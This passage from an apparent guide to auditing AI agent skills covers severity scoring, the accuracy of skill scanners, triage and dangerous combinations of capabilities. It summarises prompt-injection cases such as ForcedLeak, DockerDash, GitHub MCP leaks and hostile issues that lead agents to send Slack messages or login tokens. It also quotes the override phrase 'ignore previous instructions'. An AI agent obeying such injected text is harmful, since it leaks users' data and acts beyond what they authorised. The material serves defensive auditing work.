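The base score must come from CVSS 4.0. OWASP rules out version 3.1 scores because the metrics differ, so neither published EchoLeak score qualifies. The result is rounded to the nearest tenth and falls into the usual CVSS bands: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical from 9.0.

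The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. The default is 0.97 because a prompt injection is often plain text that anyone can reuse, and attackers can use an AI system to turn a description into a working attack.

The mitigation factor is 1.00 if protections are absent or ineffective, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. Protections count as strong only if they work under real conditions and someone has tested them. The default is 1.00.

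The factor sum adds up ten properties of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column scores the invented shop's agent.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in sandboxes or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in production or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Reads and writes within tight limits | Broad tools with high authority | 0.5 |
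| Natural language | Structured input only | Prose used for lookups and answers | Prose drives planning and tool calls | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation, strict guardrails | Wide variation, weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
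| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on roles freely | 0 |
| Other agents | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0.5 |

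The sum is 6, but some of these values are debatable. The tools score could be 1, since the mail tool sends to any address. Self-modification gets 0.5 because the reporting skill replaces part of its own instructions on every run, but another auditor might give it 0.

Finding F2, refunds without approval, can serve as an example. Suppose the auditor decides that an attacker needs an order of his own (Low privileges) and that a refund of at most $20 is a Low loss of integrity. With an easy network attack, no user interaction and no other impact, the base is 5.3. The auditor has made the attack work in a test, so the threat multiplier is 0.97:

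1. The remaining distance to 10 is 4.7.
2. The uplift is 4.7 × 0.6 × 0.97, or about 2.74.
3. The base plus the uplift is 8.04, so the score is 8.0 without mitigation.
4. Partial mitigation gives 8.04 × 0.83, or 6.7.
5. Strong mitigation gives 8.04 × 0.67, or 5.4.

If the auditor has confirmed by testing that the shop's $200 daily limit holds, "strong mitigation" is a fair description, and the score of 5.4 matches the Medium rating that F2 received under the tier rules.

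If nobody had made the attack work, the multiplier would be 0.50 and the unmitigated score would be 6.7, a Medium instead of a High. AIVSS therefore lets an auditor's uncertainty lower the severity. An owner who wants to keep severity separate from uncertainty can score the attack path as if it worked and note that it is untested.

### Why agents score high

OWASP applies the formula to one invented scenario for each of its ten core risks, with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation:

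| Risk | CVSS base | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain risk | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
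| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The base scores cover all four bands, but the formula makes seven of the final scores Critical and three High. With the default multiplier and no mitigation, a factor sum of 7.5 raises even a base of 0.1 to 7.3, so every weakness in such an agent is High or Critical. For the shop's agent, with its sum of 6, any base of 2.8 or more gives a High and any base of 7.5 or more gives a Critical. An owner with eight findings may learn little from the scores except that the agent is risky.

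OWASP says the uplift can change the order of findings considerably and recommends prioritising by the AIVSS order instead of the CVSS order. The order can change when findings come from different agents. If all the findings within one agent have the same factor sum, multiplier and mitigation, they stay in CVSS order with smaller gaps between their scores.

It is unclear whether findings in one agent share a factor sum. The definitions describe the agent, such as whether it can act without a person's approval. But OWASP tells assessors to review the factors for each vulnerability, and its examples set a factor to 0 when it plays no part in the attack. In the untraceability example, natural language and context both get 0 because the logging failure is an ordinary code defect. If both had scored 1, the result would have been 9.2 (Critical) instead of 8.3 (High).

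Scoring only the factors that contribute to the attack seems more sensible. The Claude Code key leak happened before the user gave the model any task, so the model's autonomy did not contribute. Yet a factor sum of 6 for the whole agent would raise GitHub's base score of 5.3 to 8.0. An auditor should choose one reading, apply it to every finding and tell the owner which one.

The score may also count some properties twice. OWASP asks assessors to rate the impact on subsequent systems by everything the agent can reach through its tools and other agents. The separate factors for tools and other agents then raise the score again for much the same reach.

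The base scores in OWASP's examples are also questionable. In the critical systems example, false data leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply, yet the base score is only 6.9. OWASP rated every impact on subsequent systems as None, although FIRST counts harm to human safety as one of those impacts. In the goal manipulation example, OWASP rated user interaction as Active because the attacker has to hold a conversation with the assistant. The metric is about the targeted user's actions, so the attacker's messages shouldn't count, and the base score of 2.1 is probably too low.

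### The cap on mitigated findings

The uplift cannot exceed the difference between the base and 10, so the base plus the uplift is at most 10. Strong mitigation multiplies this sum by 0.67, which limits the score to 6.7. Every finding with strong mitigation is therefore Medium or lower, however much harm it would cause if the mitigation failed.

A protection that testers have attacked and that holds under real conditions should arguably lower a finding's priority. OWASP also wants to keep the score from falling too far, because it doubts that any protection can fully contain a system whose behaviour varies.

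But the cap can produce odd rankings. In OWASP's tool misuse example, an attacker uses an agent to infect a company's internal systems, which scores 9.9. Strong mitigation would lower that to 6.6, below the unmitigated 7.1 for an assistant that gives inaccurate answers. That is reasonable as long as the protection works, but if an update to the agent breaks it, the owner has a catastrophic weakness that is still labeled Medium.

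Strong mitigation achieves surprisingly little at the lower end. F2 falls only to 5.4, still above its CVSS base of 5.3. In an agent with a factor sum of 7.5 or more and the default multiplier, all findings with strong mitigation score between 4.9 and 6.7, so they all fall in the same severity band.

OWASP calls 0.67 provisional. Its contributors agreed on the value without field data and intend to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work. The Medium cap depends on that choice, since a factor of 0.70 would let the worst findings reach 7.0 and count as High. Writing a company policy that relies on the current cap would be unwise.

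The factor for partial mitigation is more questionable. It limits a score to 8.3, so no finding with partial mitigation can be Critical. OWASP's description of partial mitigation includes protections that nobody has tested against realistic attacks, so an untested filter for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" might be enough to remove a Critical label. Elsewhere OWASP gives assessors a safer rule, which is to assume no mitigation unless they can demonstrate effective, validated protections.

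An auditor can avoid most of these problems by giving both scores, such as "8.0 without mitigation, 5.4 with the tested daily limit".

### Averages and decimals

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores. The scores are ordinal, so they rank findings, but the distances between them have no fixed meaning. A rise from 5.0 to 6.0 needn't represent the same increase in harm as one from 9.0 to 10.0, so an agent's average score has no useful interpretation. Averaging would also hide a single Critical finding among seven minor ones, even though that finding can be enough for a serious breach.

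OWASP also advises against ranking findings within a band. It treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent but considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because 6.8 is Medium and 7.2 is High.

The second half of that advice is hard to defend when one debatable factor can change a finding's severity band. In the goal manipulation example, OWASP scores self-modification as 1 because the assistant updates its own goals. Its rubric gives 0.5 to an agent that can change only its own prompts or settings, which is arguably a closer match. With 0.5, the overall score falls from 7.1 to 6.7 and the finding becomes Medium. When a score is close to a boundary, an owner should check the factors behind it before relying on the band.

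The formula has the same weakness as an average because it adds ten ordinal ratings together. It counts a half-point of autonomy the same as a half-point of persistence, but OWASP has no measurements showing that they add the same risk.

### SkillSpector's points

SkillSpector scores a whole skill from 0 to 100 to help a user decide whether to install it. According to NVIDIA, each Critical issue adds 50 points, each High 25, each Medium 10 and each Low 5. If the skill contains executable scripts, the scanner multiplies the total by 1.3.

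A skill that scores up to 20 points is rated Low and counts as safe. A score of 21 to 50 is rated Medium and gets the recommendation "caution". Scores of 51 to 80 are rated High and scores above 80 are rated Critical, both with the recommendation "do not install".

Two High issues in a skill without scripts score 50, which is still rated "caution". If the skill includes a script, the same issues score 65 and the recommendation becomes "do not install". The script multiplier is the same whether the script formats dates or runs commands from the internet, and it also raises the points for issues found only in the prose.

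Under SkillScan's rule, a skill with many Low patterns stays Low. Adding points solves that problem, but it also lets small issues alone push a skill past the cut-off. Eight Low issues in a skill with a script score 52, so a careless author with eight unpinned packages could receive "do not install" if the scanner reports each package separately. A single Critical issue in a skill without scripts scores 50 and gets "caution", even though one of SkillSpector's Critical patterns is for instructions that could cause physical harm, which may not need a script.

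NVIDIA's published sample report doesn't follow these rules. It gives 78 points to a skill with a script and two High issues, but the rules give 65. NVIDIA's list of patterns also rates one of those issues, sending data to an outside address, as only Medium. With that rating, the total would be 45.5 and the recommendation would be "caution" instead of "do not install". The sample may come from an earlier version of the scoring, but a user can't reproduce the score from the documentation.

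NVIDIA's scanning guide recommends blocking a skill's release for any Critical or High issue, whatever the total score, until someone fixes the issue or formally accepts it. A skill whose only issue is High scores 25, or 32.5 with a script. At either score, the skill could be installed with caution, but the release policy would block it. The policy is the better rule for an audit because it requires someone to examine each serious issue even when the total is low.

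## How far severity labels can be trusted

A severity label helps an owner only if findings with a high label usually deserve attention first. Scanners of public skills often give high labels too freely for owners to rely on them this way. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, collected the scanner SkillSpector's reports on 84,560 skills from the ClawHub marketplace. SkillSpector rated at least one finding High or Critical in 50.4% of the skills and advised users not to install 45.8% of them. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which ClawHub also runs, reported such findings for only 28.0%.

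### Three scanners on one marketplace

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares three scanners' results, skill by skill, for the latest versions of 67,453 ClawHub skills as of 31 May 2026. VirusTotal passes a skill's files to about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. A static analyser matches patterns in code and text. SkillSpector mainly assesses what the instructions tell an agent to do and how much access the skill requests. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were partly studying their own tools.

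At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8% of the collection, but all three flagged only 468, or 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from just one scanner. Cohen's kappa for each pair of scanners was between 0.045 and 0.082, so they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

The scanners disagree partly because they flag skills at different rates. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the static analyser 6.6%, so all three could have agreed on flagging at most 6.6%. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. But the other two scanners also disagree with each other, even though they flag similar numbers of skills. VirusTotal flagged 13% of the skills that the static analyser flagged, compared with 7.7% of all skills.

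ClawHub's automated review, ClawScan, gives each skill a final verdict. The table shows how often each scanner had flagged the skills in each group.

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analyser | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

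SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones, a smaller share than it flagged among clean skills. Koc and colleagues say this is because antivirus engines look for malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector looks for excessive access and poor disclosure. That can't be the whole explanation, because SkillSpector also parses scripts and checks for known malware signatures.

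A language model, GPT-5.5, produced 99.6% of the verdicts after reading the three scanners' results and information about each skill's origin and moderation history. The table therefore compares the scanners with another automated judgement that partly depends on them, not with ground truth. "Malicious" can also mean that a skill breaks the marketplace's rules. ClawScan gave that verdict to a browser skill that openly promotes getting past CAPTCHAs and bot detection, although the person installing it may not be the victim.

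Some of SkillSpector's labels are much better than others at separating suspicious skills from clean ones. It reported dangerous code execution in 5.2% of suspicious skills and 0.7% of clean ones. For data exfiltration, which sounds at least as alarming, the rates were 3.9% and 2.9%.

### What the surrounding repository changes

Most skills on skills.sh come from GitHub repositories, where the documentation and other code may explain behaviour that looks odd in the skill alone. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether flagged skills still looked suspicious once this context was included.

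At least one scanner had flagged 12,004 of 62,219 skills on skills.sh (19.29%). This figure probably covers only the marketplace's own three scanners, because a GPT-5.3-based check that the researchers added flagged 27.28% by itself. They also ran Cisco's Skill Scanner. Of the 27,111 skills that all five tools examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one tool, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

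Even a low flag rate per skill can affect most agents that have several skills installed. If each skill has a 19.29% chance of being flagged and the flags are independent, an agent with a dozen skills has a 1 − 0.8071¹², or about 92%, chance of having at least one flagged skill. A company that banned every agent with a flagged skill would therefore ban nearly all agents with a dozen skills. Holzbauer and colleagues saw the same effect in repositories, 45.89% of which contained at least one flagged skill.

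For the context test, the researchers drew a random sample of 3,000 skills that Cisco's scanner had rated High or Critical and the GPT-5.3 check had also scored as risky. They could download the repositories for 2,887 of them. A language model then compared each of these skills with extracts from its repository's documentation and code, and only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

The 0.52% includes only cases where the skill matched the repository's code and the repository itself looked suspicious, so it would leave out a malicious skill in an otherwise honest repository. The model also read at most three code files per repository, and no more than 100 lines from each, and an attacker could mislead it with reassuring documentation. Two people checked a sample by hand and judged all 18 available repositories benign, but with a sample that small, the true share of suspicious repositories could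 still be as high as 15% (at 95% confidence).

Even so, the test is a good reason to read the repository before acting on a flag. The automated comparison cost about one US cent per skill. Context can also reveal a danger that isn't in the skill's files. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven abandoned repositories. A stranger could have taken over those repositories' names and distributed a changed version.

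Labels from the same tool can also change quickly. Holzbauer and colleagues report that VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned by about March. Koc and colleagues report 7.7% at the end of May. The marketplace grew about fourfold in between, and the scanning may also have changed, but neither study explains the drop.

### Checking the alarms by hand

In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an open library of 163 skills for research, which their company maintains. In August 2026, Cisco's scanner recorded 988 findings in the library, 34 of them Critical and nine High. Three rules produced 28 of the Critical findings. These rules fire when a skill both reads an environment variable and makes a network call, which a skill has to do to log in to a scientific database with the user's own key.

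The maintainers had checked an earlier scan, from July, and had upheld none of its 33 Critical findings. They knew what each skill was for, which helps with this kind of check, but they also had an interest in clearing their own work. They had not yet checked the August findings, so the six Critical ones from other rules remain unresolved.

Nearly half of the 988 findings concerned groups of skills. One rule, meant to find skills with complementary descriptions, flagged 301 pairs largely because their descriptions shared common function words. The total is therefore a very poor measure of the library's security.

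*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026), a company blog post, describes a similar exercise at Workloft, a small company. Workloft ran SkillSpector, without its language model, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. SkillSpector raised 276 High or Critical findings, and the company says it read every one. These figures are self-reported, and the post doesn't mention an outside check.

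None of the 276 findings was malicious, and seven were accurate. Three of the seven concerned broad permissions that the company kept on purpose, and four concerned two older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly. The 269 false positives included documentation, test files and skills that quoted "ignore previous instructions" to warn the agent about it. Another 5,174 High findings came from one rule applied to bundled software packages, and the company left these out of its count without reviewing them.

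The company also planted ten malicious skills of its own. Blocking every skill with a High or Critical finding stopped nine of them but would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items. Relying on SkillSpector's total score would have let four of the ten through. Ten examples written by the defenders are a weak test of real attacks, but the result supports NVIDIA's policy of reviewing each serious finding.

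Yang and colleagues looked for the causes of false alarms more systematically. They ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills and examined 2,790 findings that led to false alarms.

| Cause of the false alarm | Share | A harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to credentials or local settings | 36% | A phone-call skill sends its key to the service that issued it |
| Code that might be exploitable | 19% | A script runs a command using only the user's own input |
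| Mismatch between description and behaviour | 12% | The header leaves out an optional permissions field |
| Text that resembles an injected instruction | 10% | A workflow moves to its next phase without asking |
| Installing software or fetching code | 9% | A skill gives a product's official installation command |
| Files the scanner could not fully inspect | 6% | A skill describes code that isn't in its folder |
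| Other causes | 7% | A trading skill has no risk warning |

An auditor can clear many of these findings by finding out whose data the skill uses, where the data goes and whether the task needs it.

### Why most alarms about malice are wrong

Even a much more accurate scanner than the one Truong-Le and colleagues tested would raise mostly false alarms in a registry. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of the others. At the 0.16% rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues found, a collection of 100,000 skills would contain 160 malicious ones. The scanner would correctly flag 144 of them and wrongly flag about 2,000 other skills.

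1. The scanner catches 90% of the 160 malicious skills, which is 144.
2. It also flags 2% of the other 99,840, which is about 1,997.
3. Of the 2,141 alarms, 144 are right, or about 7%.

If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the scanner's recall and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). For half of the alarms to be correct here, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 700 harmless skills.

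Scanners in published tests do worse than this hypothetical one. The table applies the formula to results from Yang and colleagues and from *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a set of labelled skills for testing scanners.

| Scanner | Test | Recall | False-positive rate | Alarms right at 0.16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter with the model Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues | 93.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6 | Yang and colleagues | 95.1% | 17.8% | 0.8% |
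| Cisco's scanner, local configuration | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 6.5% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| SkillFortify | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 55.3% | 42.1% | 0.2% |

These estimates are rough, because harmless skills in a benchmark may be harder or easier to clear than those in a registry. Even a scanner with no false positives on a benchmark may raise mostly false alarms in a registry. ClawHub's own rule engine flagged none of the 591 benign skills in the test by Yang and colleagues, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The engine caught 7.4% of the malicious skills, so if it had a false-positive rate of 0.5%, only about 2% of the skills it flagged in a registry would be malicious.

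At the 1.9% rate that Snyk found, mostly on ClawHub, the hypothetical scanner's alarms would be right 47% of the time.

Even if an alarm has only a 7% chance of being right, the flagged skill is about 42 times as likely to be malicious as a randomly chosen one. A registry would have to review about 15 flagged skills for each malicious one it found, which would take four to seven hours at 15 to 30 minutes per skill. That may well be worthwhile for a registry with thousands of users, as long as it reviews flagged skills instead of deleting them automatically.

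Adding a second scanner helps less than it could because scanners tend to make the same mistakes, such as treating any use of a key as theft. If the second scanner were as accurate as the first and their errors were independent, 76% of the skills that both flagged would be malicious. But two tools had flagged every skill in the context test by Holzbauer and colleagues, and very few of those skills still looked suspicious afterwards.

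### True risks without malice

These calculations count every alarm about an honest skill as an error. Koc and colleagues object to treating SkillSpector's flags this way because a flag may correctly describe a risk that the user is accepting. For example, one skill uses the user's existing login to copy their meeting notes to local files. It got SkillSpector's maximum score of 100 and a clean verdict from ClawScan. Both results are reasonable because the skill has sensitive access and discloses it.

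The invented shop's reporting skill, with its database key and remote instructions, is a less clear-cut case. A High label is correct as a sign that the skill needs to change, but it may be a false alarm if the shop reads it as a sign that the author is malicious.

Yang and colleagues separate intent from harm when they classify skills. They label a skill malicious if its intent is malicious, whether or not it works, and suspicious if they can't determine its intent. A skill written in good faith is risky if its behaviour can cause harm and benign if it can't. They left risky and suspicious skills out of their tests because the scanners don't explicitly distinguish those categories.

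Scanners look much more accurate when judged on a broader question. In *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two annotators with security experience labeled 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should review, and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Scanner on ClawHub | Share of its flags that were right | Share of concerns it caught |
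|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% | 61% |
| Static analyser | 75% | 22% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% |

Half to three quarters of the flags were right by this standard. The base rate was also far higher, since the scanners' results imply that about 39% of the skills deserved a flag. Every scanner also missed many skills. The annotators found a concern that they thought a person should review in 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. All these figures come from 276 skills that still matched an archive from March, so they may not hold for the whole marketplace.

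Some developers accept many false alarms to avoid misses. *SkillAudit* (2026) describes a scanner that found 90.9% of 186 weaknesses that experts had planted in 29 skills, and argues that missing a real vulnerability is worse than raising a false alarm. That is usually true of a single miss and a single false alarm, but Workloft's staff had to read about 39 findings rated serious for each accurate one, and people who do that every week may stop reading carefully.

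An audit report should therefore state whether each label rates the harm a skill could do or the likelihood that it is malicious. A shop can decide what to do from "High: this skill can read every order, and we found no sign of malice", while "High: possible data theft" could start an argument with an honest author.

### When labels are too low

Scanners also miss skills whose authors have deliberately disguised them. But in the test by Yang and colleagues, scanners with a language model had identified the threat in 934 of their 1,243 misses, then rated it too low or dismissed it. They had found nothing in only 263 cases. (Some skills are counted several times because the researchers ran each scanner with three models.) Similarly, SkillSpector flagged the one planted Workloft skill that got through, but only as Medium.

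An owner who reads only the High and Critical findings will miss such cases. If an agent has a few skills, the Medium findings are probably worth reading too, especially for skills that handle credentials or send data out.

The model a scanner uses can also change its labels. Skill-vetter wrongly blocked 6.3% of benign skills with Qwen3.6 and 30.8% with GPT-5.4, while its recall rose only from 93.0% to 94.6%. A scan report should therefore name both the scanner and the model, since a new finding may only be due to a change of model.

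### How consistently people rate

Human ratings vary too, though researchers have studied this mainly in CVSS scores for ordinary software flaws. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and later asked 59 of them to rate the same vulnerabilities again. It linked the inconsistencies more to problems in CVSS itself, such as unclear metrics, than to the raters' work experience or knowledge of the CVSS documentation. A CVSS assessment takes about five minutes on average, which leaves little time to resolve an unclear definition.

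If unclear metrics are the main problem, hiring a more experienced auditor may not help much. Settling the ambiguous points before rating starts should help more. In the invented shop, for example, two auditors could first agree whether the order database counts as part of the agent.

Reviewers on one team can agree closely with each other while another team disagrees with many of their verdicts. The two reviewers in the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues agreed on 94.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.89. (The study reports only nine disagreements, which would be 98.8% agreement across all 762 skills reviewed, so the 94.5% may refer to a smaller set.) But when Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 skills that the first team had confirmed as malicious, they upheld only 95 and judged 34 to be benign and 28 to be risky or suspicious.

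It is hard to say which team is right. Liu, Chen and colleagues had watched the skills run, and the registries removed all 157 after the team reported them, though a registry might remove a doubtful skill to be safe. Yang and colleagues required clear evidence that a skill's author meant harm. If only the 95 skills they judged malicious are counted, the share of malicious skills falls from 0.16% to about 0.10%, and 4% of the hypothetical scanner's alarms are correct instead of 7%.

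Two auditors of the same agent can learn from differences in their severity ratings if they rate each finding separately before comparing notes. If one rates the shop's unapproved refunds Critical and the other Medium, the shop can settle the disagreement by testing the $200 daily limit.

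## Deciding what to fix first

The invented shop has one Critical finding, four High, two Medium and one Low. Sorting them by tier puts F1 first but doesn't order the four High findings or show that one takes ten minutes to repair and another about two weeks. Because a tier rates a single weakness, it also can't show that two findings are really one, or that one repair has to wait for another.

An auditor can work out an order, a process security teams call triage, in six steps:

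1. Confirm that the finding is real.
2. Merge findings that have the same cause.
3. Check whether untrusted content can reach the weakness in this deployment.
4. Look for findings or capabilities that are dangerous together.
5. Weigh the exposure, the cost of the repair and any dependence between repairs.
6. Set a deadline, or record that someone has accepted the risk.

### Confirming, merging and checking reach

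The first three steps can shrink a list considerably. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, ran their own scanner on 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills. A language model checks each suspected weakness against three conditions before the scanner reports it, and has to quote evidence from the files for each one:

- **Existence:** the behaviour is a working part of the skill, not a quoted example, a test file or a warning.
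- **Reachability:** when someone uses the skill as documented, text from a source the user doesn't control can determine what the agent does, such as which command it runs or who receives a message.
- **Consequence:** the result goes beyond what the user authorised.

The scanner reported 59 findings, and three outside analysts confirmed 53 of them. After the researchers merged findings about the same vulnerable operation, 41 vulnerabilities remained. The analysts rated 31 of these Low, nine Medium and one High, based on the possible damage and what an attacker would need beforehand.

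A model's review of the skills' instructions produced 37 of the 53 confirmed findings, all 37 in categories that the scanner rates High by default. An owner who trusted those ratings would have treated at least 37 findings as urgent, while the analysts rated only ten vulnerabilities above Low.

Two findings have the same cause if one change would remove both. Findings in the same file can have different causes. The shop's F3 and F6 both concern the reporting skill, but copying the layout rules into the skill's folder wouldn't pin the charting package. If a scanner lists the database key once for the script and once for its backup, that is one finding with two locations. The merged entry should list both locations because the developer has to clean up both files.

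Reachability can differ between two companies that use the same skill. Gandhi and colleagues describe a skill in the repository of Streamlit, a tool for building web apps. The skill tells the agent to treat the details of an issue (a bug report or feature request) as a specification and to work without pausing for approval. On a public project, any stranger can direct the agent by filing an issue. Where only a company's staff can file issues, the weakness is less urgent, though an attacker who took over an employee's account could still use it.

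A source that looks internal may be open to strangers, as with the shop's delivery notes. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes an attack called ForcedLeak, in which an attacker used a public web form to put hostile instructions into a company's Salesforce customer records. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the new record, the agent followed the instructions and leaked other records through an image URL.

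A vulnerability that outsiders cannot reach should move down the list but stay on it, with the reason recorded beside it. That reason would no longer hold if, for example, the company later opened its issue tracker to customers.

### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

The developer Simon Willison (2025) warned users in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Invariant Labs' "data leak" flow has the same three elements.

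Sometimes one tool supplies all three. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues filed by strangers, open private repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed their contents. Willison lists more than a dozen products with leaks of this kind and says vendors usually fixed them by closing the outbound channel. Users who combine tools from several sources have no vendor to do this for them, so he advises them to avoid combining all three.

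Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to validate them.

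Meta's rule covers more than leaks, since changing state includes deleting a file or paying money. The shop's refunds therefore have all three properties even though no data leaks. The rule allows an agent that reads strangers' text and deletes files, which is one of Invariant Labs' destructive flows, unless the auditor counts anything worth deleting as a sensitive system.

Meta gives three ways to make an email agent comply: let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or let it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The shop can't use the first two, because the agent's job is to answer strangers and it needs some order data to do that. The shop can use the third by letting the agent send mail only to the customer who wrote in.

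An agent that follows the rule can still be unsafe. Meta says that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

The combination seems to be common. Help Net Security cites a white paper from Noma Security, a vendor, which reports that half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally also take untrusted input and have access to sensitive data. The figure counts capabilities within a single server and doesn't show that anyone could exploit them. An agent connected to several servers can also get one capability from each, so the figure is a poor guide to how many agents are exposed.

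Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026) reports another Noma finding, that 76% of MCP servers in organisations had high-risk capabilities. A label that applies to so many servers is little help in deciding which to fix first, so the combinations are probably more useful.

Some attacks don't need all three capabilities. DockerDash, one of Noma's examples, needed only untrusted input and the ability to run code. An attacker hid instructions in the metadata of a software image, and when Docker's AI assistant inspected the image, it ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine.

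### Weaknesses that exist only between skills

Gandhi and colleagues call a weakness composite if it arises when two or more skills interact, each of which is harmless or only a minor risk alone. In their example, a backup skill copies the user's access keys into a shared folder. A debugging skill by another author, who assumed the folder's recent files are only diagnostics, uploads them to a public site. If a hostile web page got the agent to run the first skill and then the second, the keys would become public, although nobody had changed either skill.

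To find such paths, the researchers' scanner builds a graph of the installed skills. It connects two skills if, for example, one writes a file that the other reads, or one calls the other by name. It then searches the graph using seven rules, one of which flags any path from a skill that reads sensitive data to a skill that sends data out.

Many connections don't appear in files because the agent carries text from one skill to the next in its context window. A language model therefore reads the instructions and proposes more connections. The final check is whether each skill's output can determine what the next skill does without the user choosing it, and whether the last action exceeds what the user authorised.

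The researchers tested the scanner on an adapted version of SCR-Bench, with 668 risky sets of skills and 657 harmless ones. The benchmark's creators had run agents with several skills in a sandbox and recorded whether harm resulted. The researchers ran SkillsGuard, an existing scanner, in three configurations.

| Method | Risky sets caught | Harmless sets flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues' scanner | 665 | 9 | 0.991 |
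| SkillsGuard with a model, low threshold | 663 | 214 | 0.858 |
| SkillsGuard with text patterns | 551 | 71 | 0.854 |
| SkillsGuard with a model, high threshold | 499 | 56 | 0.816 |
| A language model alone | 657 | 362 | 0.779 |

The graph mainly reduces false alarms. A language model alone caught nearly as many risky sets but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The scanner still relies heavily on a model. In a test on 267 of the risky sets, it found only 146 without the connections the model proposed, and missed every case in which one skill's claim of authorisation misled another.

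The scanner's score of 0.991 may overstate how well it would perform in real use. Some of its rules closely resemble the kinds of interaction in SCR-Bench, and the researchers had no other public benchmark of this type.

They also searched the 1,587 public skills for composite weaknesses, treating each skill in turn as new and all the others as already installed. They confirmed two among the about 1.26 million possible pairs, and none of the four skills involved had a finding of its own.

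One pair combined a skill that retrieves old conversations with one that posts to Slack. The researchers placed a hostile GitHub issue and a fake billing key in a stored conversation. GPT-5.2-Codex followed the hostile instruction and sent an unauthorised Slack message in two of 12 runs, while GLM-5 followed it in seven. In the other pair, a feed monitor passed on an attacker's web address, and a diagnostic skill then sent a login token to that address. The attack succeeded in five of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and six with GLM-5.

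Gandhi and colleagues found far fewer weaknesses, two among 1.26 million pairs, than Noma's figure of one half would suggest, partly because they used a stricter test. Noma counted capabilities that are present together, while Gandhi and colleagues required quoted evidence for every link in an attack path. Their scanner may also have missed some, since nobody knows how many composite weaknesses those skills contain. An auditor can use Noma's kind of count to decide where to look and the stricter test to decide what to fix.

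An agent with a dozen skills has 66 pairs to check for interactions, which a person can read through in a day or so. A thirteenth skill adds 12 more pairs. Chains of three or more skills are harder to check by hand. OWASP recommends reassessing an agent for such interactions whenever its owner adds a tool, a model or another agent.

### Exposure, cost and dependence

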